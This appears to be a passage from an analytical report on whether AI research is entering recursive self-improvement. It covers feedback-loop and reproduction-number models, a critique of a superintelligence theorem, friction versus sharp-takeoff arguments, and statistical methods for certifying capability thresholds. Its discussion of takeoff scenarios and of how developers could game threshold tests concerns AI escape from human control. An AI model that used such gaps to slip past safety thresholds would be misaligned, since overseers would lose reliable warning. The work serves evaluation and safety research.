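Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the exponent into parts with clearer meanings. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing power. Past discoveries affect the growth of efficiency directly, by making the next ones easier or harder to find. In the core loop, more efficient algorithms also lead to more capable models, which then help find better algorithms.

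The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. To find the strength of a loop, multiply its elasticities. Then add the loops together. Improvement sustains its own acceleration if

(effect of past discoveries on the pace of discovery) + (effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

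The left side is the exponent p from the growth law, applied to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the effect of past discoveries is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 percent. The core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and adding the effect of past discoveries brings the total to 0.8. AI is speeding up research in this case, but the growth rate of efficiency still falls over time unless the company adds people or chips. If better models raised the effect of capability on the pace of discovery from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise without more people or chips.

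The condition assumes that human labor, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. Companies keep adding these inputs, so their progress can accelerate even when the total is well below 1.

Full automation doesn't guarantee that a company meets the condition, either. In the model, each discovery could still make the next one so much harder that progress slows. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

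The elasticities can also change as AI improves. More capable models may need more chips for experiments, more data or more human judgment before their ideas are useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Once the company has too few chips to do so, further discoveries add nothing until it buys more.

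Some accelerations would be temporary for this reason. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes only one of two necessary training steps more efficient, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. An algorithm can also be close to its limit. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. They think this unevenness will probably cause temporary growth spurts.

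### Narrow and broad capability

The core loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at law, medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues call skill at improving algorithms narrow capability, and skill at those other kinds of work broad capability. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability and the economy kept growing at their usual pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

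A staged threshold that requires gains in every task family would miss a narrow acceleration. One based only on AI research tasks would detect it, but wouldn't show whether the system was becoming more capable elsewhere. Narrow gains could still lead to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimize benchmarks might, for instance, discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly improve their broad abilities too.

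Money can create another loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to produce even better models. In principle, this could sustain an acceleration even if AI did no research. It wouldn't count as AI-attributable acceleration, though a safety rule might still need to cover it.

### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the core loop by rearranging the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1.

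- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works like a logarithm, and a model trained with 2.7 times as much compute scores about 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
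- **The effect of capability on research effort** is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5).

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

To see whether the real effect is that large, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong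 enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate for the whole process of building a model. Changing that input alone makes the return to research about 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the gain would be about 19 percent per point, which is above even the original requirement.

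Other corrections go the opposite way. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's productivity, but research depends on chips too. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 percent per point. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster and efficiency didn't, the return to research would be lower and the requirement higher.

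In a note for METR, two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate is useful mainly for showing which measurements would change the answer, and is too uncertain to prove that a company is below the threshold.

### The reproduction number

The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. It treats an improvement in AI somewhat like an infection and calculates whether it gives rise to a larger or smaller improvement in the next cycle of development. The result is a reproduction number:

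R = χ · a / σ

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. It is unrelated to the a in the growth law. The transfer rate χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The difficulty σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

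With a gain of 3, a transfer rate of 0.5 and a difficulty of 2, R is 0.75. If the company raised the transfer rate to 0.8, perhaps by automating its code review, R would rise to 1.2. The AI would not have changed, so a test of the AI alone would not detect the increase.

The threshold is closely related to the one in the growth law. *Recursive Criticality* measures capability as the logarithm of how efficiently a system can do a fixed set of tasks. If resources are constant and there is no delay, R above 1 means progress on this scale is accelerating, which corresponds to p above 1. More money or chips can also make progress accelerate, but in the basic model they do so without changing R.

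Delay makes the threshold harder to see, so a company that had just crossed it might notice nothing unusual. An improvement doesn't affect later research until it is part of a working system, so it can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however many researchers and chips the company has. If a cycle takes six months, an improvement needs at least seven years to double when R is 1.05, but could double in six months when R is 2.

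The simulations in *Recursive Criticality* show that feedback can greatly speed up progress even if R stays below 1 or exceeds it only briefly. They use invented values for the gain, the transfer rate and the difficulty, so the dates are not forecasts. Without feedback, the simulated AI reaches a first milestone, labeled AGI, after 24 years and a second, labeled superintelligence, after 96. With a weak gain, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner. With a somewhat stronger gain, R rises to about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives around year 25.

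R falls again in these simulations because research gets harder as a field runs out of ideas. A company can therefore cross the threshold and later fall back below it, which doesn't fit well with a scale whose stages only go up.

The model also applies to groups of companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also picks up improvements from the other with a strength of 0.4. Each company's own R is below 1, but their combined R is 1.1. If every company checked only its own R, all of them could correctly report being below the threshold while the industry was above it.

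### What a developer could measure

Both models need information that only developers have. The table combines their main quantities with what is publicly known about each.

| Quantity | What a developer could record | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and growth in research spending after adjusting for prices | Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5 times (first-stage training of small models) to 10 times (the whole process) |
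| Effect of better AI on research | Progress by teams randomly given an older or a newer model | Mostly surveys of staff |
| AI's share of research spending | The cost of running models for research, as a share of all research costs | Almost none |
| Losses in transfer | The share of useful AI-generated improvements that reach the next model | No direct estimate |
| Rising difficulty | The cost of successive improvements of similar size, with the same AI assistance | No direct estimate for the current loop |
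| Delay | The time from an improvement in a model to its use in building the next one | *Recursive Criticality* assumes half a year |

The share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers is especially informative, because Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, it can replace the missing estimate of how capability affects research. They multiply the share by the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the share would have to be about half to meet the 15 percent requirement. At 0.15, even a share of 100 percent would fall just short. Those studies used different tasks and model generations, so developers would need to update the estimates before relying on the result.

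Developers could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one alone, a shortage of compute would limit what additional AI researchers could achieve. Asking managers would be cheaper than running a controlled experiment, but the results would depend on their judgment.

### Does "baby AGI" lead to superintelligence?

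Chojecki's claim is much stronger than either model's. Under his theorem, a system at AAI-3 ("baby AGI" on the Autonomous AI Scale) that meets certain assumptions will reach AAI-5 (superintelligence) after a finite amount of spending.

Most of the theorem's assumptions state that progress continues. Each of the ten axis scores, and the system's lead over expert teams, has to keep rising at no less than a fixed rate until it reaches the required level. Spending can't fall below a minimum, and the system has to keep passing the maintenance and expansion tests. A planning score that needs to go from 0.7 to 0.9 and rises by at least 0.01 per million dollars will obviously get there within $20 million, but the theorem gives no reason why the score would keep rising.

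The remaining assumption is about the slope of the index. Chojecki converts the slope to a number s between 0 and 1 and requires that

ds/dR ≥ b · (1 − s)^β

where R is now the total resources spent, b is a positive constant and β is between 0 and 1. The condition has to hold at every level of spending from AAI-3 onward. Since the right side is never negative, the slope can never fall.

An index capped at 1 can't keep rising with a slope that never falls. If a system has an index of 0.60 and a slope of 0.006 per thousand dollars, and the slope never falls, the index reaches 1 after at most another $67,000 of spending. It would then have to rise past its maximum. The same happens with any other positive slope, though the amount of spending needed to reach 1 differs.

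Even without the cap, no system could meet the assumption as written. When β is below 1, the inequality requires s to reach 1 after a finite amount of spending, but the conversion gives s = 1 only for an infinite slope. The theorem is therefore only vacuously true, because it applies to no system.

The theorem could be repaired by requiring the slope to keep rising only until the system reaches AAI-5. But it would then be nearly circular, because it would assume that the system keeps improving fast enough to become superintelligent and conclude that it becomes superintelligent.

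Chojecki also gives a weaker result that avoids the contradiction. It assumes a minimum slope on a link scale, such as log-odds, so the raw gains can shrink as the index approaches 1. Going from 0.60 to 0.95 takes 2.54 units in log-odds, so a system that gains at least 0.05 units per thousand dollars would need at most about $51,000. The arithmetic is sound, but this spending limit holds only if the system keeps improving at the assumed minimum rate. Whether it would depends on the feedback and difficulty that the other two models are meant to measure. A high index alone also doesn't qualify a system as AAI-5.

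### The case for friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already improving the process that builds it, but expects each round of improvement to lose so much to friction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Lambert's first reason is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a model's error on a single measure, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

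He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to give them useful work. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 or 400 good tasks a day, and Lambert thinks AI managers will soon have the same problem. Finally, people will still decide who gets expensive computing power, though he considers this a small obstacle by itself.

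These are plausible reasons for a lower transfer rate and weaker elasticities, but Lambert doesn't measure the size of the losses. If R would be 2 without friction, friction would have to remove at least half the gain to keep R from exceeding the threshold of 1. A 40 percent loss would leave it at 1.2. His forecast of linear progress also depends on the scale, since a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index is exponential growth in capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it.

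### The case for a sharp transition

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that smooth progress can hide a sudden change. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a book about the dangers of superintelligence, and its main comparison is with nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less than one more, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. A little more uranium makes the difference, even though the individual neutrons haven't changed. The page describes feedback loops, including AI that builds smarter AI, as a common cause of such sudden changes.

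It also points to human evolution. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in structure, and this modest difference was enough for humans to reach the moon. This is weak evidence about AI research, since it is a single case and our ancestors didn't design their children's brains. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that the comparison may not carry over and that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how far away, and it treats this uncertainty as a reason to act early.

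The fission comparison matches the reproduction number well, but it doesn't show that the change would be sudden. A loop with R just above 1 can take years to produce a noticeable effect, as in the example with an R of 1.05. The change would be sudden only if R rose well above 1 in a short time.

*Recursive Criticality* includes a way for this to happen. Research gets harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods, and a breakthrough can move that limit. Suppose capability is at 0.6 on a scale where current methods run out at 1. The formula used in the simulations gives a difficulty, σ, of 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5. If the gain after losses is 3, R is 3 / 5 = 0.6. A discovery that moved the limit to 2 would cut the difficulty to 2 / (2 − 0.6), or about 1.4, and raise R to 2.1 without any change in the AI's capability.

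## How much evidence is enough to declare a stage reached?

Testers estimate slope, curvature and the strength of feedback from noisy scores, so every estimate needs a confidence interval. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated uses. Suppose a tester estimates that a system gains 0.006 index points per thousand dollars, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.010. This is good evidence that the system is improving, because the whole interval is above zero, but poor evidence that the slope exceeds 0.005, because much of the interval is below that.

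### Where uncertainty enters

An AI system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) as

variance = (V + σ²/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task, and V measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. More runs shrink only the σ² term. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond that, the tester needs more tasks.

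Small tests also make the usual formula for an interval less reliable, because it assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which intervals meant to capture the true score 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. If a system passes every task, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true success rate were certain to be 100 percent. This matters for the Autonomous AI Scale, which allows families of only five tasks. For a system that passes all five, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 57 to 100 percent.

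Tasks that share a source also provide less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems. When every problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one set to another. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. A standard formula multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten variants per template make the variance 7.7 times as large, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

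The choice of tasks adds uncertainty even if the system's score on each task is known exactly. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the set but not on the population. A self-improvement threshold usually concerns research in general, so testers need the uncertainty interval for the population, which is wider. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a kind of statistical model that can provide this interval by estimating how much results vary between questions and on the same question.

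Using the same tasks at every reading helps with some of this. If the tasks are unusually hard, every score is too low by a similar amount, and the slope barely changes. But if AI is improving unusually fast on those tasks, every new reading repeats the same bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve, which plots scores on the same questions as training proceeds, doesn't show the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A smooth curve can therefore look precise and still be misleading about other tasks.

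Checkpoints, which are saved versions of a system, also add noise because an update can make the system temporarily slightly better or worse. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software repair tasks. With one answer per task at a single checkpoint, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, which is weak evidence. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 times, which is strong evidence. But averaging blurs any change that happens within those five checkpoints.

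The statistical model can also be wrong. METR calculates time horizons by assuming that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits the data from METR's 228 tasks without this assumption and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A system that was improving steadily would move through that range quickly, so its time horizon would seem to accelerate and then slow down. Resampling the tasks and refitting METR's model wouldn't reveal this error, because every fit would make the same assumption.

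### The block bootstrap

The errors in successive readings tend to be similar. A change the developer makes on Monday is still there on Tuesday, and a faulty tool can lower scores for a week. Thirty daily readings therefore contain less information than thirty independent ones. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, 30 readings determine an average about as well as 10 independent readings would. A formula that assumes independence would make the interval around that average too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

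A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing data and repeating the analysis on each one. The ordinary version draws individual readings at random, which destroys the correlation between neighboring days. A block bootstrap preserves most of it by drawing stretches of consecutive days. Chojecki calls for a block bootstrap over days but doesn't specify how long the blocks should be. With 30 daily readings and five-day blocks, one common version works like this:

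1. Fit a parabola to the readings and record how far each reading is above or below it. These differences are the residuals.
2. List every stretch of five consecutive residuals. There are 26, from days 1–5 to days 26–30.
3. Draw six of these blocks at random, allowing repeats, and join them into a new series of 30 residuals.
4. Add the new residuals to the original parabola. This gives a set of readings that the tester might have obtained with different luck.
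5. Fit a new parabola to these readings and record its slope and curvature.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the recorded slopes is the interval for the slope, and the middle 95 percent of the recorded curvatures is the interval for the curvature.

This accounts for noise over time but not for the choice of tasks. To account for both, the tester can also redraw the task families each time, keeping each task's daily scores together.

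The blocks must be longer than the errors usually last, and there must be many of them. AAI-2 requires only seven days of positive slope, and seven readings are too few to meet both conditions. Qiu's results show that resampling can fail badly when there are few groups. For problems from ten templates, redrawing whole templates gave nominal 95 percent intervals that captured the true score 85 percent of the time. For programming tasks from two code repositories, the figure was 53 percent, and for tasks from a single repository it was zero, because there was nothing to redraw. A block bootstrap with two or three blocks would have the same problem.

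Qiu got much better results by estimating the correlation from earlier data. Testers of self-improvement could do something similar by testing an unchanged copy of the system every day. Any change in the copy's scores would be noise, and would show how long errors last. This noise wouldn't include fluctuations from development itself, so the resulting interval might still be too narrow.

Correlation also weakens AAI-2's requirement of a positive slope for seven days in a row. If the tester estimates each day's slope from the latest 14 readings, estimates for neighboring days share 13 of them. One lucky reading can keep several consecutive estimates above zero, so seven positive estimates are much weaker evidence than seven separate experiments.

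A bootstrap should also repeat any choice that the tester made after seeing the data. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the judgment of AI systems and human experts about experiments, looked for a date when progress on one of its measures changed pace. It tried the release date of every model that had at least three others before it and three after, and chose the date with the strongest evidence of a change, in December 2025. After that date, the measure doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months when the date was held fixed. Choosing the date again in every bootstrap draw widened the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months, because the date was uncertain too.

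### Why curvature needs more evidence than slope

Slope depends on the difference between early and late readings, which may be large, while curvature depends on how far the middle readings fall below a straight line between the two ends, which is usually small. Suppose a system's index rises by 0.12 in a month while its slope doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 per month. Halfway through the month, the index is only 0.01 below the straight line. This gap is hard to detect if a typical reading is off by 0.05.

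To compare the two exactly, take n evenly spaced readings with independent errors of typical size s. Let u measure time across the window, from −½ at the start to ½ at the end, and fit

y = β₀ + β₁u + ½β₂u²

Here β₁ is the total gain over the window, and β₂ is the change in slope from start to end, multiplied by the length of the window. In a least-squares fit, the variance of a coefficient is s² divided by the sum of squares that remains in its variable after regressing that variable on the other terms.

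For β₁, the variable is u. Its average square is 1/12, so the sum is n/12 and

standard error of the total gain = s · √(12/n)

For β₂, the variable is ½u². Its average is 1/24, which the constant term can explain. The average of u⁴ is 1/80, so the average square of what remains is ¼ · (1/80 − 1/144) = 1/720. This gives

standard error of the change in slope, times the window length = s · √(720/n)

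The ratio of 720 to 12 is 60, so the change in slope needs 60 times as many readings for the same precision.

With 30 readings and s = 0.05, the standard errors are 0.032 for the gain and 0.245 for the change in slope. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the tester in the example above could expect to estimate the gain as roughly 0.12 ± 0.06, which is clearly positive. The estimated change in slope would be about 0.08 ± 0.48, too imprecise to distinguish a doubling of the slope from a sharp slowdown. To measure the change in slope as precisely as the gain, the tester would need 1,800 independent readings in the month, or 60 a day.

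Testing for longer helps much more than testing more often. The table shows the margins for the slope and curvature themselves, assuming one reading a day.

| Window | 95% margin for slope (points per month) | 95% margin for curvature (change in monthly slope, per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | ±0.062 | ±0.480 |
| 60 days | ±0.022 | ±0.085 |
| 90 days | ±0.012 | ±0.031 |
| 120 days | ±0.008 | ±0.015 |

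Taking twice as many readings in the same window would shrink the margins for slope and curvature by a factor of 1.4. A window twice as long would shrink the margin for slope by a factor of 2.8 and the margin for curvature by a factor of 5.7, because the tester would get more readings and the change would have more time to build up.

However, a system may keep improving while evidence accumulates. Suppose its slope starts at 0.04 per month and grows by 0.04 each month. After 60 days, the margin of error for curvature is still about twice the true value. After 90 days, the test has roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting the acceleration, but by then the slope has quadrupled and the index has risen by 0.30. A certifier can wait for this evidence, but a safety rule that required it would take effect late.

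These margins are also too optimistic for most real data, because errors are correlated. If a company replaces its model every two months, testing the current one every day mostly repeats the same measurement. Public data on AI progress cover a limited number of models, and curves with very different shapes can be fitted to them. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's measurements and produced a forecast that soon levels off, while METR's exponential forecast rises faster and faster.

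Testers can detect an acceleration sooner if they accept more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and with moderate noise its method detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated progress didn't speed up, the method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. The method chooses the date where the trend seems to change, divides the later slope by the earlier one, and reports an acceleration if the ratio is high enough. It doesn't require the ratio's uncertainty interval to exclude steady progress. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation. A certifier would need a stricter test because this one raises so many false alarms.

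### Testing many families

A scale that tests every task family separately has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that no family is accelerating and that each test wrongly reports an acceleration 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With N families, the chance that none passes is 0.95^N, and the chance that exactly one passes is N · 0.05 · 0.95^(N−1). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more pass by luck:

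| Families | At least one passes | At least two pass | Error rate per test that keeps "at least two" at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1.8% |

The chance of at least two false passes matters for AAI-3's optional condition, which requires acceleration in two families.

In practice, the tests aren't independent, because the same system takes them on the same days. This can raise or lower the chance of two or more false passes. If all the tests always passed or failed together, that chance would be 5 percent for any number of families, which is lower than the 8.6 percent for 10 independent families but higher than the roughly 2 percent for five.

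With 20 families and an error rate of 0.5 percent per test, the average number of false passes is 0.1. The chance of two or more false passes is at most half that average, or 5 percent, however the families' results are correlated. But with such a low error rate, each test needs much stronger evidence to pass. The tester could often allow a higher error rate per test by drawing the same blocks of days for every family in the bootstrap, which preserves the correlation between families and shows how often several would pass together by luck.

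Requiring a system to pass in every family makes false alarms very rare, but it can also make the tester miss most real crossings. AAI-5 requires a system to outperform expert teams in every family, and Chojecki suggests a lead of about two standard errors. If a system's true lead is large enough to pass each test 80 percent of the time, and the tests are independent, it passes all of them only 11 percent of the time with 10 families and 1 percent of the time with 20.

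Testers can avoid some of this by combining the data before testing. If 20 families have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of their average curvature is about 4.5 times smaller than that of one family's curvature, which makes a general acceleration much easier to detect. The combined test can't show that any particular family is accelerating, and a rapid change in one family could disappear in the average, so a safety rule may need both combined and individual tests.

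### Checking until a test passes

Developers will want to test repeatedly, since a single yearly test could miss a crossing by months. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system isn't accelerating and every monthly test uses fresh data with a 5 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. When each test adds new readings to the old ones, the tests share data and the risk grows more slowly, but it is still about 19 percent after ten evenly spaced tests. A company that stopped at the first positive result and published only that result would appear to have 95 percent confidence.

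*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only if the number of questions is chosen in advance. It can fail if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results.

One remedy, called alpha spending, divides the acceptable error rate (alpha) among the planned checks. A tester who plans 12 checks and accepts a total risk of 5 percent could allow each check an error rate of about 0.42 percent. This works even if the checks share data, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

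The budget can also cover an unlimited number of checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives check n a share of the budget equal to 6/(π²n²), and these shares never add up to more than the total. With a total of 5 percent, the first check gets 3.0 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent. For a staged threshold, this formula would use most of the budget on the earliest checks, when there is the least data. A tester who expects a crossing in two years should save more of the budget for later, but has to decide this before testing begins.

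Spending the budget in this way produces an always-valid interval, which keeps its guarantee however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop. *CELEUS* (2026) constructs such intervals using imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true score, the method starts with one unit of money and bets that the results will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The interval contains every value for which the money hasn't yet reached 20 units.

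The extra freedom makes the intervals wider. With 1,000 independent pass-or-fail results, the formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a margin of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 from the same type of formula if the tester commits to checking only once, after all the results are in. Betting methods can often produce narrower intervals, but some loss of precision is unavoidable.

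*CELEUS* and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation* also address a simpler problem than self-improvement, because they estimate one score on a fixed set of questions. Their methods could save money by showing when one checkpoint has answered enough questions, but the slope depends on scores from many checkpoints. For slope and curvature, a tester can schedule the checks, divide the error budget among them, and use a block bootstrap at each one. This works only if there are enough blocks to estimate such small error rates reliably.

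A Bayesian tester instead starts with a prior, their beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it to a probability for each possible slope. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that these probabilities remain valid whatever rule the tester used to stop, since they depend only on the prior and the data. But this doesn't limit how often the tester raises a false alarm. If the prior treats all slopes as equally likely and the tester keeps checking a flat system, the probability of a positive slope will eventually exceed 95 percent by chance. The paper also warns that the method can fail if the model changes during the evaluation. A self-improving system is supposed to change, so the tester would need a statistical model that includes the improvement.

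Repeated checks can cause the opposite error when a developer may continue only after showing that its system is *below* a threshold. If the developer fails to show this and tries again every week, it may eventually get a favorable result by luck. The error budget then has to cover every attempt, including the failed ones.

### Proving a crossing and ruling one out

A tester needs a lower confidence bound above the threshold to show that a system has crossed it, and an upper bound below the threshold to rule out a crossing. Each claim requires only a one-sided bound, which at 95 percent confidence is 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, instead of the 1.96 used for a two-sided interval.

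The table uses a threshold of 0.10 index points per month, with the same daily readings as before.

| Window | Estimated slope | Lower bound | Upper bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.172 | Undecided |
| 60 days | 0.12 | 0.102 | 0.138 | Crossed |
| 30 days | 0.08 | 0.028 | 0.132 | Undecided |
| 60 days | 0.08 | 0.062 | 0.098 | Not crossed |

After 30 days, a tester who looked only at the estimates would say the threshold had been crossed in one case but not in the other, although the data don't support either conclusion.

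When data are scarce, the two standards of proof also give developers opposite incentives. If safeguards start only after proof that a system has crossed the threshold, a developer that wants to avoid them benefits from testing as little as possible. The developer benefits from better tests if development may continue only after proof that the system hasn't crossed it, because poor data then mean a pause or stricter safeguards.

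This difference is extreme for curvature. With 30 daily readings, the upper bound on the change in slope is about 0.40 above the estimate, so a developer whose system was improving at a constant rate usually couldn't rule out a rise in slope from 0.10 to 0.40 per month. A rule that required the developer to rule out such a rise would fail that system and most others, while a rule that required proof of acceleration would usually miss a system whose slope really had risen that much. A threshold on level or slope is therefore more practical for decisions within a month, and curvature can confirm the result later.

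Chojecki's optional condition for AAI-4 requires only that the *estimated* curvature be no lower than a small negative limit, without using either bound. Suppose the limit is −0.05 and a family's true curvature is −0.10, so the family should fail. With 30 daily readings, noise would lift the estimate above the limit about 42 percent of the time. Better data would reduce this chance, so a system that was slowing down would be more likely to pass if it were measured poorly.

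Scarce data can also create false agreement. Jafari and colleagues recommend estimating the feedback exponent on two separate sets of benchmarks and checking that the results agree within their confidence bands, but with little data the bands are so wide that almost any two results will agree. A stricter check would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that limit. Jafari and colleagues also intend their tests to fail safe when the evidence is ambiguous. For a test of runaway growth, that would mean declaring a system safe only if the upper bound on its exponent was below 1, so an estimate of 0.8 with an interval from 0.4 to 1.2 would not be enough.

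A test that fails to show a threshold was crossed is informative only if it was likely to detect a crossing. Testers can calculate this likelihood before they start. In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent error rate. A somewhat noisier test with 198 questions and one answer to each could detect a difference with the same reliability only if it were at least 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce that minimum to 7.5 points. If a threshold corresponded to a gain of 5 points, either version of the 198-question test would often miss it.

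Testers can decide when to stop a test as the results come in. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps collecting answers until the upper bound on a model's error rate reaches the permitted limit or the lower bound exceeds it. The same idea could apply to a staged threshold, but the procedure might run for a very long time if the true value was close to the threshold. If the true value is half as far from the threshold, roughly four times as many readings are needed within a window of fixed length. A safety rule therefore has to specify what the developer may do while the result is undecided. It could, for example, keep the stricter safeguards in place until the upper bound falls below the threshold.

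## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

AI progress has probably sped up since 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. It is harder to tell how much of the speedup AI caused, because companies also hired more people, bought more chips and adopted new training methods over the same period.

### The change in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for an acceleration in four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward.

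| Measure | What it covers | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results from many benchmarks | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Combined math index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Because the second row uses a logarithm, an acceleration there means that the doubling time itself has become shorter.

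For the math index, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability from its answers to individual questions. The formula for the chance of a correct answer is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

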